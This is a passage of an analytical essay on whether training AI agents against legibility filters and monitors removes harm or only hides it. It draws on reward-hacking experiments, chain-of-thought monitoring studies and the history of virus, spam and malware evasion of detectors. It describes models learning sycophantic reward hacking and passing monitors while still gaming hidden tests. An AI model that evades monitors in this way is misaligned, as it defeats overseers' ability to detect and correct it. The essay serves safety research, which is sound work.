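# Does training or selecting AI agents against a legibility filter make them safe, or only make harm look transparent?

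## What a legibility filter is and how pressure acts on it

A legibility filter is a check that accepts or rewards an AI agent's code, reasoning or output because its form looks readable and safe. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing and running programs, searching files and sending messages. Developers rely on these filters because people cannot read everything that agents now produce. An agent may come to pass a filter because it has stopped doing harm, or because it now does harm in a form the filter lets through. The question is which happens when developers train agents to pass a filter, or keep only the agents that do.

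GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, runs an everyday version of such a filter. According to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), GitHub now automatically analyses code from agents such as Claude and OpenAI Codex for security problems by default. A tool called CodeQL searches the code for potential vulnerabilities, a second check compares newly added software packages with a database of known flaws, and a third looks for access keys and tokens in the code. If the analysis finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the work.

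One hopes the agent usually resolves the problem by removing the flaw, but a change that merely stopped the scanner from recognising the flaw would also clear the alarm. Nothing in GitHub's account suggests that agents do this, but the scan result would look the same if they did. GitHub credits the checks with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since it introduced them for its own agent in October 2025. That figure can only include flaws the scanners recognised, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

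### Form and behaviour

A syntactic monitor is a filter that judges text or code by its form, without observing what it does. A static detector, such as a virus scanner, is a syntactic monitor that inspects a program's file without running it. A sound checker is stricter than an ordinary static detector because it accepts a program only if it can prove that the program has a stated safety property.

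Checks of behaviour run a system and observe what it does. GitHub's coding agent is subject to checks of both form and behaviour. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), it runs the project's linter and tests as well as security scans. A linter checks form by reading code for style and likely mistakes. Tests check behaviour by executing the code and comparing the results with what the programmers expected, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

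A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, and a monitor, often a second language model, can read that text for signs of trouble. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) define monitorability as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether it will cause harm. They call it a core pillar of the company's safety cases, and they expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. Reasoning that shows no signs of trouble is evidence about an action only while it reflects how the model chose that action.

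Training or selecting an agent against a filter can produce *benign behaviour* or *evasive transparency*. Benign behaviour means that the harmful conduct has stopped, as shown by a check that doesn't involve the filter. Evasive transparency means that the harmful conduct continues in a form that the filter scores as open and safe. The filter gives both the same score, and any scoring rule loses some distinctions in this way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every evaluator as a compression of what people care about, which maps many different outputs to one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive identical scores.

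### Reward and what it pulls on

Most of the pressure in modern AI training comes through reinforcement learning. In each round, the model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule is a proxy for what the developers want, which they can seldom write down in full. Wang and colleagues write r\* for the true worth of an output and r̃ for the score it receives, and they call the difference, r\* − r̃, the proxy gap.

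Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the intended task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a medical chat exercise in which the model earned a full point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, and half a point if it was wrong but agreed with the patient's guess. Half of the patients' leading questions pointed to an incorrect diagnosis. Models could therefore earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and they learned to do so without any prompt or prior training that encouraged it.

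Developers often add a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from a reference model's behaviour. The quantity that training then maximises is

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ reference model),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they drift apart, and β sets the price of drifting. A high β keeps the model close to where it started. This limits how far training can carry a model towards an unusual way of pleasing the filter, but it puts a price on distance alone, and a move towards honest work costs as much as an equally long move towards evasion. If the reference model already does the harmful thing now and then, the penalty also holds some of that conduct in place.

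The principle behind this is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." According to Wang and colleagues, high scores in training go with real quality at first, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs of a kind rarely used in building the evaluator, where the score depends mostly on surface features. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) adds, drawing on the literature, that the gap between score and quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy rather than of the optimiser's intent. Evasive transparency therefore requires only a filter with a blind spot and a process that rewards outputs falling within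 it, not an agent that plans to deceive anyone.

### Training pressure and selection pressure

Training pressure changes one agent's parameters so that it scores better on the filter. Selection pressure leaves each agent unchanged, and the developer keeps, copies or deploys the agents that pass and drops the rest. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses a small calculation to argue that selection is not a gentler form of training.

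Suppose that 10% of the models a developer can produce are aligned (roughly, they pursue what their developers intend), and that 90% of aligned models pass a certain test, as do 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who makes models one at a time and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Now suppose the developer trains against the test instead, and that a small change of parameters can make any failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change. If it does, nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

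The same post restates Goodhart's law in terms of probability. Let A be the property that matters and B the property of passing the test. A high P(A given B) applies to models that nobody pushed towards B. Once someone pushes models towards B, the probability that a passing model has A is often just P(A), the base rate. The post gives the example of a prize for speakers of French. A judge who stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase will mostly reward French speakers, but if the judge puts the phrase on a poster beforehand, the prize will mostly go to people who looked it up.

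How much selection helps depends heavily on how common aligned models are and how well the test separates them from misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models pass the test only twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. In practice, developers also use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, rather than drawing models at random. This is a kind of search, and the post concedes that it can overfit to the test.

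A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the calculation treats the odds that a model is aligned before the test as fixed, when training can change them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal those prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. In the example above, this gives 1/9 × 9 = 1, an even chance. Training on the test may lower the ratio but improve the prior odds. Even if the ratio falls to 1, so that passing the test is no longer evidence of alignment, training gives better odds than the example's even chance whenever it raises the share of aligned models above one half. The reply suggests that this might happen because, early in training, it may be easier for a weak model to acquire the disposition the test looks for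 than to fake it, and the disposition may then persist. It also questions whether successive attempts are independent, since the same people with the same ideas make them, so a string of failures ought to lower confidence in the next model.

The reply seems right that neither policy is better in general. Whether pressure mostly improves the agents or mostly degrades the filter is an empirical question, and counting how many agents the filter still flags doesn't settle it.

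### Why the number of alarms is not enough

A filter's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a filter with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% checks 1,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful, it flags 80 harmful agents and 45 harmless ones. That makes 125 alarms, and 20 harmful agents pass. The developer then applies pressure, by training or by selection, and later checks 1,000 agents again. Now there are 65 alarms, about half as many. The drop has at least two possible explanations.

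| | Harmful agents | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Alarms | Harmful, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pressure | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 20 |
| Later, if behaviour became benign | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 | 4 |
| Later, if agents became evasive | 100 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 80 |

In the benign case the filter works as well as ever and there is less to catch: 20 harmful agents remain, the filter still flags 80% of them, and only 4 pass. In the evasive case all 100 harmful agents are still there, the filter now flags 20% of them, and 80 pass, four times as many as at the start. Mixtures fit as well. Sixty harmful agents flagged at 30% give 18 true alarms and 47 false ones, again 65. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, any pair that satisfies

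harmful agents = 15 ÷ (true positive rate − 0.05)

produces the same count. A still lower count would not help. A population with no harmful agents at all sets off 50 false alarms, and so does a population with 100 harmful agents that have become indistinguishable from the harmless ones, with 5 true alarms and 45 false.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard correction, which recovers the true share of cases from the observed share of positives when both error rates are known. In its example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in an East African study, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. Applied to the 65 alarms with the filter's original rates, the same formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02,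 or 20 harmful agents. In the evasive case, that estimate is wrong by a factor of five. As Edwards and colleagues stress, the correction requires that the error rates carry over from the validation data to the population under study. Pressure to pass the filter may prevent that.

Wong and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems while a monitor penalised suspected reward hacking. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success during training. Most runs under realistic monitors still ended in reward hacking. Artificial monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made their mistakes at random, did as well or better, because random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn. So the 80% in the example might hold up during training if the filter's misses were random, but the misses of real filters mostly have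 a pattern.

A held-out check, a measure of actual behaviour that plays no part in training or selection, separates the two histories. Zhou and Tao (2026) used hidden tests as such a check in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained a model on programming problems with one visible test each and penalised it whenever a monitor's score rose. With two of their monitors, the median score at the end of training was zero in all six runs, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. For each monitor, the runs differed only in their random seed. Six runs of one 8-billion-parameter model cannot establish how common each result is, but they show that a low score is compatible with either history.

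A held-out check must be large enough to give a precise estimate. The corrected HIV estimate of 2.4%, for example, has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the validation study included only 32 women known to be uninfected. The check must also stay held out, because a developer who chooses agents by its results makes it part of the filter. OpenAI spreads the risk across several measures. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate as a separate problem.

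Evidence on which outcome prevails comes from six kinds of source. Malware provides the longest record. Its writers have spent decades getting programs past static detectors, which shows what sustained pressure does to a filter, although people did the adapting. Proofs establish what a static check can guarantee for every program, but not how often the bad cases occur. Incentive models identify when an agent gains more from real improvement than from gaming, provided each takes as much effort as the model assumes. Controlled training experiments, including those that train on a model's reasoning, come closest to a direct answer because researchers can vary the filter and measure behaviour separately, though they often use small models and artificial tasks. Incidents at AI developers involve the large models themselves, but nobody designed them as experiments. Studies of selection among agents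 can show whether discarding the agents that fail is enough to produce evasion when no one trains against the filter.

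## How viruses changed under signature scanners

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or onto disks. The early viruses for IBM-compatible personal computers, in the second half of the 1980s, made identical copies of themselves, so they were easy to find. A researcher looked for a run of bytes that occurred in every copy of a virus and was unlikely to occur anywhere else, and added this *signature* to a list. The first scanners, which Nachenberg (1997) calls "glorified string-searching programs" in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, were the simplest kind of static detector. They searched each file for the signatures on the list.

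Signatures worked well against viruses that researchers already had. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues report in *Fighting Computer Viruses* that a typical signature had 16 to 30 bytes, out of the several thousand in a complete virus, and rarely raised a false alarm. Their group at IBM wrote software to choose signatures automatically. It measured how often short byte sequences occurred in a large collection of legitimate programs, then picked the part of a new virus least likely to appear in one. The weakness of signatures was that a virus could usually do the same work with different bytes.

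Virus writers exploited this weakness in stages for about fifteen years, and scanner makers responded each time. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes scanners growing stronger as virus writers developed new ways to vary their code. The viruses varied more and more in appearance but kept the same function, copying themselves from program to program.

### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

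An encrypted virus carries most of its code in scrambled form, along with a short routine that unscrambles it. Cascade, from 1987, was an early example. Bassham and Polk (1992), in *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say that Cascade's encryption served to hinder both analysis and detection. The unscrambling routine still looked the same in every copy, so scanner makers took their signatures from it. Nachenberg reports that this worked in most cases, but the routines were so short that their signatures matched innocent programs more often. Some scanners therefore added a second step, in which they tried to decrypt the code and check it.

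A polymorphic virus also varies its unscrambling routine. Mark Washburn wrote the first, 1260, which became known in 1990, although Bassham and Polk date it to 1989. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it in Virus Bulletin (1990) and found that the longest run of bytes common to all infected programs was three, too short for a signature. The virus otherwise behaved mostly like Vienna, the older virus Washburn had built it from, so it is a clear example of a virus that changed its appearance but kept most of its behavior. Skulason also stressed that 1260 could still be detected, because every copy had to contain the same few working instructions somewhere near its start.

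To use that fact, a scanner needed a test written specifically to check whether a file's opening bytes could be one of the virus's many forms. Some companies could not write one. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a chapter in a history of viruses by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon Software, explains that many vendors had been taking their search strings from a newsletter, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product. Two years later, many products still could not detect Washburn's viruses. Vendors who did write the tests got more false alarms, because a test that matches many forms is more likely to match a harmless file too.

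Tequila, which appeared in April 1991, was the first polymorphic virus to spread widely. According to *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, the next chapter of the same history, a few scanners could detect it by May, but the major ones did not all do so reliably until September. The chapter explains that reliability matters because a virus can spread again from even the 1% of infected files that a scanner misses. Each time the user cleans the machine and this happens, more missed files accumulate, until the only infected files left are ones the scanner cannot recognise. The user, who has seen fewer infections each time, thinks the virus has gone.

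Ször and Ferrie describe the same process with a higher miss rate. Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus researcher, tested scanners on viruses built with a polymorphic toolkit and found that most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Suppose a virus has infected all 1,000 programs on a machine, the scanner misses one new infection in ten, and the virus reinfects every program the user restores. The scanner then flags 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ files in round n, and the files it has missed stay infected.

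| Cleaning round | Files the scanner flags | Infected files it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 |
| 5 | 590 | 410 |
| 10 | 349 | 651 |
| 20 | 122 | 878 |
| 40 | 15 | 985 |

In this example, the alarms fall by more than 98% even though every program is infected at the start of every round. The virus varies at random, without anyone rewriting it, and repeated cleaning removes the copies that the scanner recognises. This selection pressure on copies of a single program is enough to fill the machine with infections that the scanner doesn't detect.

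### Emulation and heuristic analysis

In early 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, the toolkit in Bontchev's test. It let other writers make their viruses polymorphic without writing the polymorphic code themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported that many scanners could not find the first virus to use it. But Joe Wells, a researcher at the company Certus, found that he could detect these viruses by looking for the shared engine instead of the individual virus. Alan Solomon, who had also worked out the engine's code, said it was "not a threat", though he called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain". More engines followed, and *1993 Polymorphics and Engines*, a later chapter of the Dr. Solomon history, predicted that they would make hard-to-detect viruses easier and easier to write.

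The more general answer was emulation. An emulator is a simulated computer in which a suspect program can run without touching the real one. A polymorphic virus has to unscramble its main body before it can do anything, and the unscrambled body is the same in every copy. The scanner runs the program in the emulator for a while, then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. It doesn't have to break the encryption, however complicated, because the virus unscrambles itself as it runs.

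Emulation cut the time a researcher needed to add detection for a polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. Nachenberg, an antivirus researcher at the software company Symantec, estimated that an elaborate polymorphic engine often took its author weeks or even months to write. Nachenberg judged that the battle against polymorphic viruses was "under control", though the wider war was far from won.

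A scanner using this method has to limit how long it runs each program, and Nachenberg compares choosing that limit to Alan Turing's halting problem. Running each program for five minutes would have caught almost all polymorphic viruses but made the product too slow for the average user. The method also missed whole classes of polymorphic virus, which Nachenberg thought might be no harder to write than the others.

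Heuristic analysis looks for traits that viruses tend to share, so it can catch a virus that nobody has seen before. One kind watches a running computer for viruslike activity, such as changes to important files. Kephart and colleagues note that this kind is prone to false alarms because some legitimate programs do similar things. They also trained a neural network to scan files for patterns of three to five bytes, which correspond to instructions that carry out infection. An ordinary program might contain one of these patterns, but many of them together were almost certain evidence of a virus. This was still a static check, though it looked for code that a virus writer could not change as freely. Other products combined heuristics with emulation and let a suspected virus copy itself inside the simulated machine. Ször and Ferrie, also of Symantec, call that approach very effective and say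 it improved the false positive ratio.

In 2001 they reported that people in the field considered most polymorphic viruses boring, and that most current products dealt with them fairly easily. They add that these were the products that had survived. Polymorphic viruses had put an end to some scanners, and macro viruses, which spread through documents, put an end to others in the mid-1990s. So scanners performed well in 2001 partly because the bad ones had disappeared, and people who had relied on those had much weaker protection while they were using them. The surviving products no longer relied on reading the file alone, because they had begun to run the program and examine what it produced.

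### Metamorphic viruses

The move from DOS to Windows set virus writers back by years. Ször and Ferrie put the peak of DOS polymorphism in 1996, after which writers had to learn to infect a new kind of program. Most scanners could already emulate Windows files when the first fully polymorphic viruses for 32-bit Windows, Marburg and HPS, appeared.

A metamorphic virus varies its whole body, so a signature has no constant text to match, even in an emulator. A few had existed under DOS but caused little trouble. On Windows, they began with Regswap in December 1998, which a slightly looser search pattern could still catch. Evol followed in July 2000. In early 2001, a Russian writer using the name Zombie released Zmist, which Ször and Ferrie call one of the most complex binary viruses ever written.

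Even so, Ször and Ferrie describe Zmist as comparatively easy to detect with a tool that reads a program's instructions in order and tracks the ones that matter, using an emulator if necessary. Many products lacked such a tool. ACG, a metamorphic virus from the DOS period, appeared regularly in comparative tests, yet most antivirus software still missed it from time to time. Adding detection for a single difficult virus could also slow a scanner by 5 to 15%. Ször and Ferrie also warned that some viruses replicate only under particular conditions, so tests under other conditions miss them, and that no emulated environment would ever expose all of them. Those viruses required detailed individual analysis.

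Virus writers meant to vary a virus's form while keeping its function, but at the extreme the disguise began to interfere with the function. *Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) reports that Simile, released in March 2002, had about 14,000 lines of source code, and that the engine that changed its form made up about 90% of the virus. Apart from spreading, Simile only displayed messages on certain dates. It caused a minor outbreak in Spain. In tests it also ruined some files by accident, which the paper attributes to its extreme complexity. Whale, a very large virus from 1990, had fared worse. The Dr. Solomon history says that it mostly crashed the computer, and that a couple of dozen search strings were enough to find it.

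Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*, found no real metamorphic viruses in the wild after Simile and attributed their rarity to the difficulty of writing a decent engine. Some existing metamorphic viruses were good enough that antivirus products could still miss them. Konstantinou also described malware writing passing from teenagers to professionals who worked for organised crime and were after confidential information, so the lull does not show that scanners had made people give up writing malware.

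### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A scanner that searches for known bytes gives virus writers a reason to change those bytes, but no reason to make their programs harmless. An incident that Virus Bulletin reported in November 1993 comes closest to training against a known filter. Someone had allegedly published some of the search strings from McAfee's Scan, a popular scanner, on bulletin boards where people exchanged viruses. Antivirus researchers then received a collection of 250 new viruses, all very minor variants of old ones, apparently modified to get past that scanner. The changes were so small that many other scanners still recognised the variants. A second filter may likewise catch an agent that has adapted to the first, as long as nobody has trained or selected the agent against both.

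But the most evasive viruses were not the most successful. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years and found that even older antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses. Antivirus software helped a great deal within organisations that used it well, but changes in computers, rather than antivirus software, explained which viruses rose and fell worldwide. Windows 3.1, for instance, often would not start on a machine with a typical file-infecting virus, so users got rid of the virus whether or not they knew they had one. Presumably a virus could do well without any disguise because so many machines had no good scanner. If an AI developer makes every agent pass the same filter, no agent can avoid it, so the pressure to pass should be stronger than it ever was on viruses.

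Viruses may even have been under some pressure to become milder. Bassham and Polk observed in 1992 that destructive viruses were more likely to be eradicated, and that the ones that survived best tended to be harmless, to copy themselves many times before doing anything else, or to use some new technique. Their evidence is a short list of widespread viruses, so it is only suggestive. Destructive viruses were probably eradicated more often because people notice damage and act on it. If so, the pressure came from what the viruses did to people's machines, which a signature doesn't measure, and it didn't stop the mild ones from copying themselves without permission.

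The biggest difference between viruses and trained AI agents is that a virus has a writer who wants it to spread. The writer will reject any change that stops it spreading, even one that gets it past a scanner, and so would never accept benign behaviour. A trained model may have no such harmful aim to preserve, and there may be nobody trying to preserve one for it.

Not all virus writers wanted to do damage. Sarah Gordon, a researcher who spent years interviewing them, told The Register (2005) that the vast majority of viruses were technical challenges, written by people with no conception of the damage they could cause. The Independent's *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* describes a study in which Gordon compared 60 virus writers with a standard model of ethical development and found most of them within the norms. The Swiss programmer who wrote Tequila didn't mean it to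 spread; a friend stole it and planted it on a software vendor's master disks. But the writers insisted that their programs be able to replicate, and much of the harm followed from that, whether they wanted it or not.

In training, the reward can play the virus writer's role. If the harmful conduct itself earns reward, as agreeing with a patient's wrong guess did in the medical exercise by Wong, Engels and Nanda, training favors keeping that conduct while changing how it looks. The history of viruses seems a fair guide in that case, but a poor one if the conduct earns nothing, because dropping it may then be as easy as disguising it. Adaptation can also be faster in training, which scores a great many attempts automatically, whereas a virus writer might spend months on one engine. Unlike antivirus companies, which had no say in who wrote viruses or how, an AI developer decides whether to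 train an agent against a filter at all.

The virus record also leaves out the people who stopped, because antivirus laboratories collected programs and a writer who gave up produced no more of them. The collections therefore do not show what share of writers responded to scanners with better disguises and what share quit. Gordon's research, as Virus Bulletin (1999) summarised it, found that virus writers were not a homogeneous group and could be expected to "age out" of the activity. This suggests growing up as a reason for quitting, but leaves open whether anyone quit because scanners improved.

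## Measured evasion in malware and spam

The history of virus scanners is mostly about individual programs, but researchers have also run large archives of spam and malware through detectors to count how often an evasive trait appears, or how much a detector misses as it ages. A trait may disappear once filters check for it, or persist alongside a filter that detects it. A detector may also miss more and more until someone retrains it on newer examples.

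Such counts are weak evidence about harm because, like the virus collections, they don't show whether spammers gave up or found a new disguise. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much spam got through or what it cost recipients, and they rarely know either.

### Which spam traits died out

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter with several hundred rules. Each rule looks for one feature of a message, such as a subject line in capitals, and a match adds to the message's score. The filter usually treats a message as spam once the score exceeds 5. Old versions remain available, so researchers can test a filter from 2003 on spam from 2009.

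In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb used these rules to sort spam traits by how their use changed over time. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman report Pu and Webb's counts and repeat the analysis on 169,274 messages received by South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007.

| What became of the trait | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
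| Coexisted with the filter | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half of the traits died out in both studies, but the agreement may be partly accidental. Pu and Webb did not publish how they sorted the traits, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own method, which counts a trait as extinct even if it was never present. Irwin and Friedman warn that this and other differences severely limit the comparison. Each study also used a single version of the filter, so neither shows whether a trait declined before or after the filter began testing for it.

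Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, addressed that problem by running six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million messages. The messages dated from 1998 to 2010 and came from spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam). After each new version was released, most of the traits it had begun to detect became rarer. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and invalid dates from 23% to 4%. Illegal characters in the subject line were one exception. They appeared in an average of 1% of spam before the filter looked for them and 5% afterwards, and became rarer only after 2008.

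Calais Guerra and colleagues interpret the declines as spammers reacting to the filter. That is probably right for many traits, but the timing doesn't always fit. One group of disguises based on HTML, the formatting language of web pages, began to decline at the end of 2003, but the first version with rules against it came out in June 2004. Other filters may have caught it sooner, or spammers may have had other reasons to move on. Developers also write rules for the spam they currently see, so a rule often arrives when its trait is near its peak and would have declined anyway. The January 2007 version was the best of the six for more than 65% of spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of spam sent in 2007. The study has no comparison group of traits that nobody filtered, so it can't show how much of that drop the filter caused.

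### Traits that persisted, and traits that might return

Some spam hardly changed even after filters could recognise it. Calais Guerra and colleagues grouped spam messages by which versions of the filter caught them. One group, 36% of the total, mostly got past the versions from 2002 to 2005, while those from 2007 and 2009 caught about 99% of it. This group still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the period. They suggest that some spammers were using old software or still believed the old methods worked.

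The filter may still have worked, because a spam trap records what spammers send, whether or not a filter would have stopped it from reaching a real person. Such spam, like undisguised viruses, may have been profitable anyway because many people had poor protection. So a trait can coexist with a detector that works very well for everyone who uses it, and the harm then falls on people who don't.

The disappearance of a spam technique may not be permanent either. SpamAssassin's developers removed rules that no longer seemed useful, including 347 of the 655 rules in the 2002 version when they prepared the next one. Another group of messages, 11% of the total, got past every version fairly well. Most of these messages dated from before 2002, and Calais Guerra and colleagues think that earlier filters had nearly eliminated this kind of spam and that developers then stopped looking for it. By 2010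 it had begun to increase slightly. The researchers also saw signs that spammers were returning to methods from 2006 that the newest version detected less well than its predecessor did.

None of this shows whether spam did less harm over the period. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013) examined this question in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, after the security company Kaspersky reported that spam's share of email had fallen to a five-year low in 2012. They analyzed 5.1 million messages from the same archive, which by then extended into 2013, and concluded that the spam business was changing rather than dying. The archive received more spam over time, and the most common topic changed from business offers to account notices, many of which imitated social media companies to steal passwords or lead people to harmful pages.

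Neither measure of volume is conclusive. The archive depends on one person's trap addresses, and a single address caused a large spike in 2006. Spam's share of email can fall because people send more ordinary email. The change in spam's topics may matter more. A stolen password is usually worse than an unwanted advertisement, so the harm per message could have risen while the volume fell, though Wang, Irani and Pu did not measure losses.

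### How often malware hides from analysis

When defenders began running suspicious programs in emulators and similar environments, malware writers responded with programs that look for signs of such an environment and hold back harmful activity if they find any. The largest counts of evasion in malware cover this tactic, so they measure evasion of checks on a program's behaviour.

Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, analysed 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019. They found that the prevalence of evasive samples rose slightly, by 12%, but that the methods those samples used changed significantly. Someone who tracked only the methods popular in 2010 might have concluded that evasion was dying out.

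*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) gives yearly figures for a shorter period. The researchers ran 20,000 malicious Windows programs from each year between 2016 and 2020, for five minutes each. Their tool recognised 53 methods of hindering analysis and countered many of them, so that the program would keep running and perhaps try others. Of the programs that started, 32.0% of those from 2016 used at least one method. The share fell to 29.8% in 2018 and rose to 40.4% in 2020. Among harmless programs, it was 8.4%.

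The percentages depend heavily on what counts as evasion. The four most common signs all turned out to have widespread legitimate uses. When Maffia and colleagues ran malicious programs with and without countermeasures against these four, the programs behaved the same in about 92% of cases, so the researchers excluded those signs. The most common one occurred in more than 55% of the samples in each of their collections, including the harmless programs, so counting it would have classed most malware and most ordinary software as evasive.

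They also measured harmless programs only once, rather than year by year, so part of the rise after 2018 could come from changes in how people build software in general. About 60% of the malware from 2020 used none of the methods they counted, so the share of evasive programs is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

One kind of evasion did decline, as fewer programs checked whether they were running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use. Maffia and colleagues attribute this to companies moving much of their ordinary work onto virtual machines, which meant that malware avoiding them would miss many of its intended victims. On that account, malware writers gave up a way of hiding because it got in the way of doing harm, not because of detectors, so the decline differs from that of the extinct spam traits. A developer who saw the same decline in a filter's statistics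 could easily mistake it for an improvement.

The newest measurement, from June 2026, concerns persistence, a program's ability to keep its place on an infected machine. van Nielen, Oliveri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 48,873 samples of Windows malware and found that only 55.2% were persistent, although analysts generally expected the vast majority of active malware to be. Standard tools for detecting persistence also produced many false alarms and missed many real cases. The study covers a single collection and does not measure change over time. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a familiar trait of harmful programs as a necessary one, because a filter that flagged only persistent programs would have passed almost half of these samples.

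### Detectors that decay

Many modern static detectors are classifiers, which learn from examples of malicious and harmless files instead of searching for signatures. Published results for Android malware have looked close to perfect. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

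*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years and argued that flawed testing had commonly inflated scores, which ran as high as 0.99. A 2024 paper, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues), extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a well-known classifier, scored 0.85 when the training and test sets were random samples of apps from all years. It scored 0.47 when the training apps came from 2014 and the test apps came from the next four years. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

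Random mixing helps the classifier because malware comes in families of related programs. If one member of a family is in the training set, the classifier will probably recognise its relatives in the test set, including those that appeared years later. In actual use, the classifier has no examples of families that don't exist yet.

A detector's score also depends on the proportion of malware in the test. The filter in the earlier example, which raised 80 true alarms and 45 false ones on 1,000 agents, has a precision of 0.64 and an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 of the agents were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would raise 720 true alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 score would rise to 0.89. Kan and colleagues found that Drebin scored 0.98 when they mixed the years and made both training and test sets 90% malicious. They estimate that about 10% of Android apps were malicious in the period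 they studied.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 is therefore a more realistic estimate of performance, but it doesn't measure evasion, because a detector can lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to get past it. Kan and colleagues attribute decay to changes in operating systems as well as in methods of attack. Harmless apps also change as Android gains new functions and developers adopt them, and a classifier trained in 2014 was trained without examples of those functions. In one test by Kan and colleagues, the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, and Drebin scored only 0.30. They point out that a classifier in that position may learn to separate old apps from new ones instead of malicious apps from harmless ones.

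Performance decayed less for Windows programs and PDF files. Kan and colleagues conclude that detectors need regular retraining and retuning to keep their performance stable. Retraining teaches a detector about malware that people have identified since it was last trained. Better scores afterwards mean that the detector has caught up, but they don't measure whether there is less malware.

### Files that every scanner missed at first

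*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating evasion. It covers more than 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. No product initially flagged 6,315 of the malicious files, but at least five products flagged each one in a second scan at least 30 days later. The files were identical at both scans, so only the detectors had changed.

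Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of their ordinary files and tested it on the last 12. They also tested it on the initially missed files, and on malware from families absent from training, each time alongside the same 303,000 harmless files. Their main measure summarises precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of malicious files in the test.

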